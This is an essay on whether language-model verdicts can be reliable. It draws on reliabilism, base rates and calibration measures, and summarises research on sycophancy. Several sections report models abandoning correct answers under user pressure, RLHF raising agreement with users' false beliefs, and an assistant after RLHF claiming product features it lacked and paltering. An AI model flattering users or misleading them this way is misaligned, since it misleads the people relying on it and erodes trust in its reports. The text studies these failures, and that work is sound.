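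The physicalist then suggests calling an inference valid if it is useful. The interactionist replies that a valid inference always preserves truth but not always usefulness. For example, one can validly derive "1 = 1" from a rich and useful theory, but that conclusion is no use to anyone. Popper concludes that logical standards are abstract objects, part of what he calls World 3. Materialism may be true, he says, but materialists cannot claim that rational argument supports it, because they treat the standards of argument as an illusion.

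Popper has a point about standards of correctness. Nothing in physics makes 54 the wrong answer to 7 × 8, and a materialist needs to explain what does. But this is no reason to think that a physical process can't regularly produce correct answers, and the interactionist conceded early on that one can. Someone who relies on a calculator needs its answers to match arithmetic, but doesn't need to know what numbers are.

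The dialogue also shows that selection and learning can produce conformity, as design can. An engineer tests a circuit against arithmetic and discards it if its sums are wrong. Selection and learning likewise keep what passes some test and drop what fails it, without anyone having to plan the result. What the surviving process conforms to depends on the test.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but nobody writes the rule that the trained model uses to output "True" or "False". No one has proved that a language model's verdicts are correct in the way that a circuit designer can prove that an adding circuit adds, so the calculator example does not apply to those verdicts without further argument.

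Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, argues that a language model is right only by accident, even when it has found a sound rule. From enough examples it may learn modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". But if its developers had trained it on carefully chosen fallacies, the same method would have led it to an invalid rule, such as inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". He compares the model to a broken clock that someone happens to look at when it is right.

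This comparison treats two processes as one. Training takes in text and produces a model, and the model then takes in a claim and produces a verdict. Bad text would have produced a bad model, but it doesn't follow that a model trained on good text gives unreliable verdicts. Similarly, the fact that a factory would build faulty calculators from a faulty wiring plan is no reason to distrust the ones it builds from a correct plan. The broken clock shows the same time whatever the hour, whereas a model that has learned modus ponens can give different verdicts on valid and invalid arguments.

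Menuge adds that retraining on fallacies would make the model stop following the rule, whereas a student who had followed the proof of its soundness would keep it. If he is right, the student has an insight that the model lacks, which is Menuge's main thesis. But this argument has less bearing on whether the model's present verdicts are reliable, just as a thermometer can be accurate today even if someone could miscalibrate it tomorrow.

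His example does show how much depends on the training. If training would not have penalized a false verdict, we have no reason to expect that it removed the model's tendency to produce that verdict.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training usually begins with next-token prediction. The program gives the model a stretch of text and computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

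loss = −log P(the token that actually came next).

Reducing the average loss pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If 90% of the texts that answer a certain question name Fincher and 10% name Coppola, the average loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This stage penalises a false claim to the extent that writers seldom make it in that context. When nearly all of them share a misconception, it penalises the correction instead. The facts affect the loss only through the people who wrote the text, who usually know who directed a film but may be wrong about a drug.

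Supervised fine-tuning generally applies the same loss to a curated set of prompts and responses. The loss penalizes a false claim if whoever wrote the responses, whether a person or another model, got the matter right. If the writers habitually went along with a user's mistakes, the model learns to do the same.

Preference training rewards approval. In the common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what follows. In the usual version, the reward model assigns each response *y* a score *r*(*y*) such that

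P(raters prefer *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

Training then raises the language model's expected reward while keeping it close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to

(starting probability of *y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model starts with a 30% chance of agreeing and a 70% chance of correcting them. If agreement earns one unit more reward than correction and β is 1, the chance of agreement rises to about 54%. If the model had started with only a 1% chance of agreeing, the same difference in reward would raise that chance to about 2.7%. Preference training therefore does the most harm where the model starts out undecided.

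A false claim loses reward if raters notice it and mind it more than they like being agreed with. How strongly they prefer one response matters, as well as how often. Suppose raters favour the agreeing response over the correction by 60 to 40 in nine kinds of comparison and favour the correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth, all equally common. Raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, but the average log-odds in its favour are slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives corrections the higher average score. Raters who share the user's misconception are a harder problem, because they may penalise the correction in good faith. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

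To see how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions and added pressure from a user with a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but it favoured the wrong answer on too many to rely on it without checks.

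Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with a test. A program may compare the final answer with a key, run code against unit tests or pass a proof to a proof checker. If the test is correct, a false final answer gets no reward, however pleasing it is. But a test that checks only the final answer does not penalise a false step that happens to lead to the right one. Questions without checkable answers, such as whether a business plan is sound, cannot be part of this training.

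### When an origin counts against a verdict

Training helps to explain every output of a language model, including the correct ones. People who dismiss a chatbot's verdict by saying "it says so only because it was trained to" therefore need a further reason to discredit that verdict.

Philosophers have discussed the same objection to human beliefs. G. A. Cohen noticed that he and others who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while his contemporaries at Harvard mostly rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This is unsettling, but it isn't obvious why. Roger White, in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), argued that explaining what caused a belief does little by itself to undermine it. When such an explanation does cast doubt on a belief, the doubt often comes from something else, such as the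 discovery that equally able people disagree.

Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) proposes that learning about an influence on a belief should lower our confidence to the extent that it gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question. Under this test, we need evidence of error before we lower our confidence, but we don't have to prove first that we are reliable. Requiring that proof would threaten nearly all our beliefs, since we cannot assess our faculties without using them.

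On this test, a verdict's origin in training can count for it or against it. If a model was trained on arithmetic against a correct answer key, then "it was trained to" is a reason to trust its answers. If a model endorses a user's pet theory, and we know that its raters liked endorsements whether or not the theories were true, then its training is a defeater for the endorsement. The word "only" in the dismissal implies that the training had nothing to do with the truth, and anyone who uses it has to show this for the kind of question at hand.

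Someone who relies on a model can also reasonably ask for more than Vavova's test demands. We cannot test all our own faculties without relying on some of them, but we can test a new instrument before we trust it. Someone who has no evidence that a chatbot is reliable about drug doses has good enough reason not to act on its verdict about one, even without evidence that the verdict is wrong.

The best-known argument from origins is Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism, first published in 1993. Naturalism here is roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. Plantinga asks how probable it is, given naturalism and evolution, that human faculties are reliable, meaning that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. He says that selection acts on behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. In his example, a prehistoric man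 named Paul wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul survives as well as someone who knows that tigers are dangerous. Plantinga also suggests that on naturalism the content of a belief might have no influence on behaviour at all. He concludes that the probability is low or impossible to estimate, and that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution therefore has a defeater for all their beliefs, including those two.

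Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that selection can act only on the available variants. Plantinga can imagine false beliefs that would work as well as true ones, but he has not shown that the available false beliefs would have been equally adaptive. Paul's error saves him from the tiger, but a brain that produced such errors would have to match each one with a suitable desire. Evolution seems more likely to produce a general capacity to recognise danger. Other critics objected that we have further information about our faculties that makes their reliability likely.

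Plantinga's worry has a close counterpart in AI training, where approval takes the place of survival. Preference training rewards responses that raters like, and a false response can win their approval as easily as Paul's false belief gets him away from the tiger. Training on checkable answers largely fixes this problem within its domain, because it rewards answers for being true. A developer can also check a model's verdicts against an answer key, as DeVille could check Sam's, so she doesn't have to estimate the model's reliability from its origin.

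### Evidence that training pulls verdicts away from the truth

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at 13 points in the training of five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the models assigned to each option.

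A model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and the probability of the option that the user suggests. If these are 0.8 and 0.1, the lead is log 8, or about 2.1. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. A push of 1.5 leaves this model's answer unchanged but would overturn an answer with a lead of 1. A model may therefore rarely change its answers because the user's opinion has little effect on it, or only because its leads were large to begin with.

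Base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Like the chat models later trained from them, they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. Mentioning an option without endorsing it produced at least half of the professor's effect. Later training mostly preserved the ranking of sources and multiplied the models' leads by between two and twenty, but accuracy changed by only a few points on most of the question sets.

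The results were different in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no evidence. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the reply was instead "I think the answer is B", with B a wrong option, the later-stage models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. One of them, OLMo-2, gave up all the correct answers it had held most firmly.

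If such a model would have switched to a correct suggestion just as readily, it is about equally likely to agree whether the user is right or wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right. But training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5's released version gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did. The study covers only short answers without reasoning, in two-turn conversations.

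Recent evidence suggests that much of a model's sycophancy is already present before preference training, which many researchers blame for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, repeating them at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had reached at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is roughly what one would expect from Shapira and colleagues' result, since a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others need not change the average much.

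Training on checkable answers did not fix the problem either. OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 82% after preference training to 94% after the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers. Opinions can't be checked in this way, so that stage's reward did not directly penalise echoing them. The same stage changed the rate by less than two percentage points in Tülu 3, so the rise may be specific to OLMo 3's training.

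The two studies seem to conflict over base models, but their methods differed. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions 59–78% of the time when a user objected, compared with 43–68% for the final models. The objections escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, and the models answered in free text that another model graded. A base model that keeps its answer when asked only "are you sure?" may still abandon it when shown a fabricated citation, so neither study's figure is a general rate at which base models give in.

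The evidence also does not rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. In all three model families, the responses that raters preferred scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning text also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report a case in which preference training did great damage. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant has private information that either shows whether the cheapest product has the feature or leaves the question open. There were 1,200 scenarios for each of the three possibilities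 (has it, lacks it, unknown). Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF tuned it for immediate user satisfaction, and used another model to classify each version's claims.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

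Before RLHF, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. After RLHF, it was only 1.4 times as likely. A shopper who started out thinking the product had a 50% chance of having the feature should have become 88% confident on hearing the claim from the assistant before RLHF, but only 59% confident on hearing it from the assistant after RLHF. Evaluators gave the assistant more top ratings after RLHF.

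The loss does not seem to come from confusion about the products. Liang and colleagues also asked the models the question in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of the answer as the model's belief. They define a Bullshit Index as 1 minus the absolute correlation between this probability and what the model claims to the user, where 0 means claims follow the measured belief and 1 means they are unrelated to it. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model could identify the truth as well as before but had become less committed to reporting it. Part of the rise may be a statistical effect, since a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all the claims are positive. The measured "belief" is also just another output in a different format.

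This training aimed at immediate satisfaction, which is an unusually bad target, and the models were small. The results show how inaccurate a model's claims can become when it is trained for approval and nothing in the reward checks them against the facts, but not that preference training usually has this effect. Paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, also became more common after RLHF and did nearly twice as much harm to users' choices. It would be hard for a user to detect. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but omit its high risks, and a user who checked the returns would find the statement true.

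## What reliability would require of a system's verdicts

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, the theory that a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces. This theory gives a direct reply to the argument that causally determined judgements have no standing.

Goldman observed that the cause of a belief affects whether it is justified. The detective who believes the butler is guilty only because she dislikes him has an unjustified belief, even though she has good evidence in the fingerprints. Perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection usually justify the beliefs they produce, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation do not. Goldman proposed that the processes that justify beliefs all produce mostly true ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008),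 he left the required proportion vague, though it must be well above 50% and need not be 100%.

All of these processes, good and bad, are causal. Seeing a tree causes a belief, and so does wishing for something. A belief therefore cannot be unjustified merely because it has causes, and whether it is justified depends on which causes it has.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, points out that reliabilism makes justification partly a matter of luck. Vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even though someone living there could have the same experiences as someone living here. But a woman who is lucky to have good eyesight isn't guessing when she reports a tree outside her window.

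Goldman wanted to explain justification without relying on notions such as evidence or rationality. This makes his theory convenient for assessing machines, since anyone with an answer key can measure how often a system is right without first deciding whether it reasons. But the theory is about beliefs, so it does not apply directly to a model's verdicts if the model has no beliefs.

The reliability requirement may still apply to the user's belief. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that a listener's justification for accepting what an informant says depends partly on how reliably the informant formed the belief. On his view, if the informant's process falls just short of the standard, the listener's belief is unjustified too, even if she did nothing wrong in accepting it. Goldberg's informant is a person, but the idea extends naturally to a chatbot. The process that produces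 a user's belief then includes the model's computation as well as the user's thinking.

Goldman also needed a rule for inference, because flawless reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. He required inference to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields true conclusions from true premises, but he also required the premises to be justified. Many of a model's verdicts depend on premises. If a user pastes in a news story and asks whether the minister resigned, a model that reads the story perfectly will still repeat any mistake the reporter made about it.

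### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but has never checked it and has no evidence for or against it. One day a hunch leads Norman to believe that the US president is in New York. A reliable process produced this belief, so the simple theory counts it as justified, but BonJour thinks that is wrong. Norman has no reason to believe he is clairvoyant, and if he doesn't believe it, he should wonder how he could know where the president is and drop the belief as an unfounded hunch.

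In Keith Lehrer's 1990 version, a surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that combines an accurate thermometer with a small computer that generates thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and believes it without checking. Lehrer denies that this belief is justified. Beddor observes that the belief's precision adds to the doubt, since people cannot normally tell the temperature to half a degree and Truetemp has no reason to think he is an exception. The same doubt applies when a chatbot outputs "83.7% likely".

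Suppose a model gives accurate verdicts about drug interactions but has no information about its own accuracy. If BonJour and Lehrer are right, those verdicts would not be justified even if the model had beliefs, because justification also requires some grounds for thinking oneself reliable.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence against his own clairvoyance. If Norman had such a power, he would have noticed himself forming beliefs he could not explain and later finding them true. He has not, so he should conclude that he is not clairvoyant, and that conclusion is a defeater for his belief about the president. Beddor tests this reply with Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The infant has not lived long enough to collect evidence against his power, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified, while granting that some readers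 will still find something wrong with it.

A pocket calculator is like the infant because it holds no information that bears on its reliability. A language model may be more like the adult, because its training text probably includes many reports of chatbots making things up. If information stored in the weights can count as a model's evidence, which is far from clear, a reliable model could have a defeater for its own correct verdicts.

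The philosopher Jack Lyons thinks the two men's beliefs are unjustified because of how they got their abilities. He argues that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and Truetemp's implant did not. A trained model meets the learning half of this condition. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a species that has evolved clairvoyance, and one member born without it who acquired it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him just as justified as her relatives'.

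Whether or not Truetemp's belief is justified, his surgeon has an excellent reason to believe him when he tells her it is 74.5 degrees, because she knows how accurate the implant is. A stranger at a bus stop doesn't know this and so lacks her reason to believe him. Someone who trusts a chatbot without any evidence of its accuracy is in Norman's position, because she forms beliefs through a process that may be reliable but has no grounds for thinking that it is.

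Juan Comesaña illustrates the same point with a trainee doctor who sees a pattern of symptoms that only one condition can cause, but who has not studied the material. The symptoms perfectly indicate the condition, yet they give him no support for the diagnosis. Likewise, a verdict of "true" supports a claim only for someone who has some idea how often the system outputs "true" for false claims.

### Which process to measure

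Anyone who wants to know how reliable a system's verdicts are has to decide which cases to count. Conee and Feldman (1998) raised this difficulty, known as the generality problem, against reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of her window one sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind her belief could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. All of these descriptions are correct, but each covers a different set of cases, with its own error rate. Until someone specifies which description counts, reliabilism does not settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

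Erik Olsson says that a description of a belief-forming process can be too narrow or too broad. If it fits only a single case, the process is completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether that one belief is true. If it is too broad, it groups together beliefs that clearly differ in how well justified they are.

Suppose a chatbot is given "7 × 8 = 56" and outputs "True". The process whose reliability matters might be described as producing outputs, producing verdicts, producing verdicts on arithmetic, or producing verdicts on arithmetic under this wording. The first hardly has an error rate, because some outputs, such as limericks, are neither true nor false. The others will usually have different error rates. If the process is narrowed to a single prompt, greedy decoding makes the single-case difficulty a practical one, because the error rate is either 0% or 100% and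 nobody can tell which without already knowing the answer.

Some philosophers turn to common sense for the right description of how a belief was formed. Beddor reports an experiment by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Some participants also rated how reliable the characters' processes were, and their ratings correlated strongly with other participants' ratings of how justified the characters' beliefs were. For a chatbot, though, the common-sense description is probably "I asked the AI", which applies equally to questions about film credits and drug doses.

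Lyons and others instead use psychology to identify the process. For Lyons, the process is the algorithm that handled the information, together with the values of any factors that systematically affect it, such as lighting or attention. Beebe suggests dividing the cases until no further division makes a statistical difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dutant and Olsson object that this procedure either fails to pick out a single process or makes reliability the same as truth. Greedy decoding illustrates the second problem, because the cases can be divided down to individual prompts.

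The psychological approach works better as a method of testing than as a definition. A developer can vary the topic, the wording and the surrounding text, find which of them change the error rate, and report those cases separately. The amount of data limits how finely she can divide the cases. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right, its accuracy on that mix of questions is probably within two percentage points of 90%. If only 20 of the questions concern drug doses and it gets 18 of them right, its accuracy on doses could easily be as low as 70%.

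A listener does not need to find the one correct description. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it in detail. But if Henry has seen her shoot only from close to the hoop, he knows little about her shots from halfway down the court. Similarly, a chatbot's user needs test results for a range of cases that she can recognise as including her own question.

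The range is also limited in time. The philosopher Matthew Frise points out that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Weather forecasting, for example, is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. If a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, last year's test results may no longer apply.

### Separating true claims from false ones

Even if a system's error rates are known and constant, how much confidence its verdicts warrant depends on what proportion of the claims it evaluates are true. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and a second system, the evaluator, marks as "true" 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It marks 720 answers "true", of which 630, or 87.5%, are correct. On a harder set of 1,000 answers, only 200 are correct. If the evaluator's rates stay the same, it marks 420 answers "true", of which 180, or 43%,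 are correct.

| | Easier set (700 correct) | Harder set (200 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked "true" | 630 | 180 |
| Wrong answers marked "true" | 90 | 240 |
| "True" verdicts that are right | 87.5% | 43% |
| "False" verdicts that are right | 75% | 97% |
| All verdicts that are right | 84% | 74% |

The share of claims in a set that are true is its base rate. The ratio of the evaluator's two rates is 3 in both sets, so a verdict of "true" raises the odds that a claim is true from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1 on the easier set. On the harder set, it raises them from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, so a claim the evaluator calls true is still more likely to be false. The bottom row of the table doesn't show this, and someone who heard only that 74% of the evaluator's verdicts on the harder set were right would greatly overestimate how often its "true" verdicts are right.

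A second evaluator, which outputs "true" for every answer, is right at the base rate, which is 70% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one. On a third set, in which 950 of the 1,000 answers are correct, it is right 95% of the time. The first evaluator would be right only 89% of the time there, because it would reject 95 correct answers and accept 15 wrong ones. Judged by the proportion of correct verdicts, the second evaluator is more reliable on this set, yet its verdicts carry no information. A user who knows the base rate had equally good reason to believe the answers before she consulted it.

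For a verdict to add anything, the process must therefore separate true claims from false ones as well as produce a high proportion of correct verdicts. In discussing knowledge, philosophers draw a similar distinction between safe and sensitive beliefs. Beddor explains that a belief is safe if it is true in the most similar situations in which the person forms it by the same method, and sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. On the third set, a verdict of "true" from the constant evaluator resembles a belief that is mostly safe but not sensitive. The parallel is loose because the philosophical definitions concern possible situations, while the table counts actual cases.

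Better separation of right and wrong answers makes a large difference on the harder set. If the evaluator marked only 3% of wrong answers "true", it would accept 24 of them along with the 180 correct ones, and 88% of its "true" verdicts would be right. But its error rates may rise on harder questions. A plausible mistake in advanced chemistry is probably harder to spot than a misspelt capital city, so 43% could well be too optimistic. Users also tend to check claims they already doubt, which suggests that a smaller share of those claims is true than in many test sets.

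Published figures for language models span a similar range. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked models to verify true and false statements. GPT-3.5 correctly judged 89.8% of the true statements but only 49.4% of the false ones. If it accepted every false statement it got wrong, it was only about 1.8 times as likely to accept a true statement as a false one, so its high score on true statements mostly reflects a tendency to say yes.

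A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models. The older models correctly judged 84.8% of true statements and 71.5% of false ones, which on the same assumption gives a ratio of 3, as in the worked example. The newer ones scored 91.1% and 91.5%, for a ratio of almost 11. Even with this large improvement, if only one claim in five were true, about 27% of the claims the newer models endorsed would be false. Models released since the study may do better still.

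### Stability under rewording and pressure

Test results are a poor guide to a system's reliability if its error rate changes with a user's phrasing or something else in the conversation. A verdict should therefore stay the same when the wording changes in ways that don't affect the claim.

A system's verdict should not stay the same merely because the system ignores every correction the user offers. Beddor gives the example of Dina, who sees a red sculpture in a museum and hears from a staff member that it is white but lit by red lights. Even if the staff member is mistaken, Dina is no longer justified in believing that the sculpture is red.

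Suzgun and colleagues tested models on the same true statements in several wordings. The models accepted 85.7% of them when asked a bare question and 91.2% when the user first asserted the statement. Acceptance was 92.1% when the user introduced the statement with "I know that" and 83.7% with "I believe that". Some of this difference may be reasonable, since people who say they know something tend to have better grounds than people who say they believe it. But a model that simply defers to confident users will look more accurate on true statements.

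Whether deference makes the verdicts more informative depends on how much it also raises acceptance of false statements. Suppose that a model accepts 28% of false statements after a bare question, and that "I know" raises this by the same 6.4 percentage points as it raised acceptance of true ones. The ratio of the acceptance rate for true statements to the rate for false ones then falls from about 3.1 to 2.7. Although the model accepts more true statements, its verdict of "true" is now weaker evidence that a statement is true.

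The study's best-known result concerns whether a model will acknowledge that a user holds the belief he has just stated. A user who says "I believe that" before a false statement does believe it. According to Nature Asia, the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, because they corrected the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. Reliability on one kind of question can therefore fail to carry over to a closely related one, since models that were right about more than 90% of statements did much worse when asked about the user's belief in the same kind of statement. The models were not necessarily wrong about the facts in these cases, and their corrections may have been accurate.

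Misleading context can cause much larger changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues collected 995 questions that an open model, Qwen3-30B, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context showed a group of other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis. These were answers rather than verdicts of "true" or "false", but an answer also presents a claim as true.

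The main experiments used four open models and two kinds of interference. In the conflict condition, the added text gave a wrong answer, either from supposed peers or from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. In the misleading condition, the added text was true but irrelevant, such as accurate statements about Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. A model that changes its answer in the conflict condition may be taking testimony into account, as Dina should. A change in the misleading condition is harder to excuse, because true facts about Leibniz are no reason to give up Newton.

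Xu and colleagues suspected that a model would hold on to a fact more firmly if it also knew related facts. For each target question, they wrote several neighbouring questions about the correct answer and computed a score:

neighbourhood score = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours. If the model always gets the target right but gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6. All the target facts in the comparison had a *p*₀ of 1, so repeated sampling would not have shown that some were less secure than others.

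Facts were more secure when the model also knew the neighbouring facts. When peers interfered, accuracy fell by 23–29% for the third of the facts with the lowest scores and still fell by 11–19% for the third with the highest. The gap between these groups persisted across versions of Qwen2.5 with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size. Accuracy fell much less in the main tests than in the pilot, so neither figure is a general rate of decline.

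Making the models reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. For Qwen2.5's less secure facts, it increased the loss from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn helped in nearly every setting, and for Qwen3's less secure facts it cut the loss from 28.8% to 16.0%. The models that Yao and colleagues tested often did worse on a second turn, but in those tests the first answers were correct and the user disagreed with them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, misleading text had already made many of the first answers wrong, so there were more errors to correct on the second turn.

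Accuracy on plain questions does not show how stable a system's answers are. Xu and colleagues used different methods to teach Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had initially got wrong. Training on paraphrased questions and answers brought its accuracy on plain questions to 92.4%, but its accuracy under interference averaged only 30.9%. A second method then trained the model further by adding various contexts to each question and teaching it to respond as a frozen copy did without them. This left accuracy on plain questions almost unchanged, at 93.0%, but raised average accuracy under interference to 60.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that such training could also entrench errors and make a model resist evidence that corrects them. A test of stability therefore has to include accurate corrections as well as misleading text.

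## Calibration of stated and computed confidence

A verdict of "80% likely" is harder to check than "true", because no single case can show that it was wrong. Even if the system is well calibrated, about one in five of the claims it rates at 80% will be false. To check its calibration, someone has to collect many such verdicts and see whether about 80% of the claims are true.

That record can show calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true. The record can also show discrimination, which is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones, and a system can have either property without the other.

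### How to measure them

Suppose two systems assess the same 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true. System A gives every claim 70%. System B gives 95% to 600 claims, of which 570 are true, and 32.5% to the other 400, of which 130 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B helps a user tell true claims from false ones. If she keeps only the 600 claims that B puts at 95%, she discards 270 of the 300 false claims, along with 130 of the 700 true ones.

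System C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B but assigns them confidences of 99% and 90%. It therefore discriminates just as well as B but is badly overconfident.

| | System A (always 70%) | System B (95% or 32.5%) | System C (99% or 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.254 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.116 | 0.249 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by confidence and adds up, over all the bins,

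(share of claims in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of them that are true|.

System C's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.575, or 0.254. The result can depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a system gave 90% confidence to half its claims and 50% to the other half, and 70% of each half were true. The ECE would be 0.2 if each half had its own bin. It would be 0 if all the claims shared one bin, because their average confidence is also 70%.

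The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a system that gave 50% to everything would score 0.25. If a group of claims is true with frequency *q*, and a system gives each of them *p*, its average score on the group is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures miscalibration. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a system cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. The second term measures the uncertainty that remains within the group, and a system reduces it by sorting claims into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false. The first term is zero for both A and B, so the difference between A's score of 0.21 and B's score of 0.116 comes entirely from the second term.

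The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. C scores as well as B because AUROC depends only on how claims are ranked by confidence. Someone with C's record could correct C's confidence levels by reading 99% as 95% and 90% as 32.5%, but no such correction would make A informative.

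### Where the numbers come from

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, computed confidence from token scores. They gave an open model, Llama 2 7B, yes-or-no questions about passages from Wikipedia, picked out its scores *u* for "Yes" and "No", and calculated

P(Yes) = e^*u*(Yes) / (e^*u*(Yes) + e^*u*(No)).

If the score for "Yes" is 4 points higher than the score for "No", the formula gives 98%, but claims given 98% are not guaranteed to be true 98% of the time. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides both scores by a constant fitted on questions with known answers. Dividing by 2.5 turns the 98% into 83%. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the claims unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Giovannotti and Gammerman instead set aside a fifth of their questions to learn how often the answer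 was "yes" at each score level, and this gave better calibration than temperature scaling. Both corrections depend on future questions resembling the ones used to fit them.

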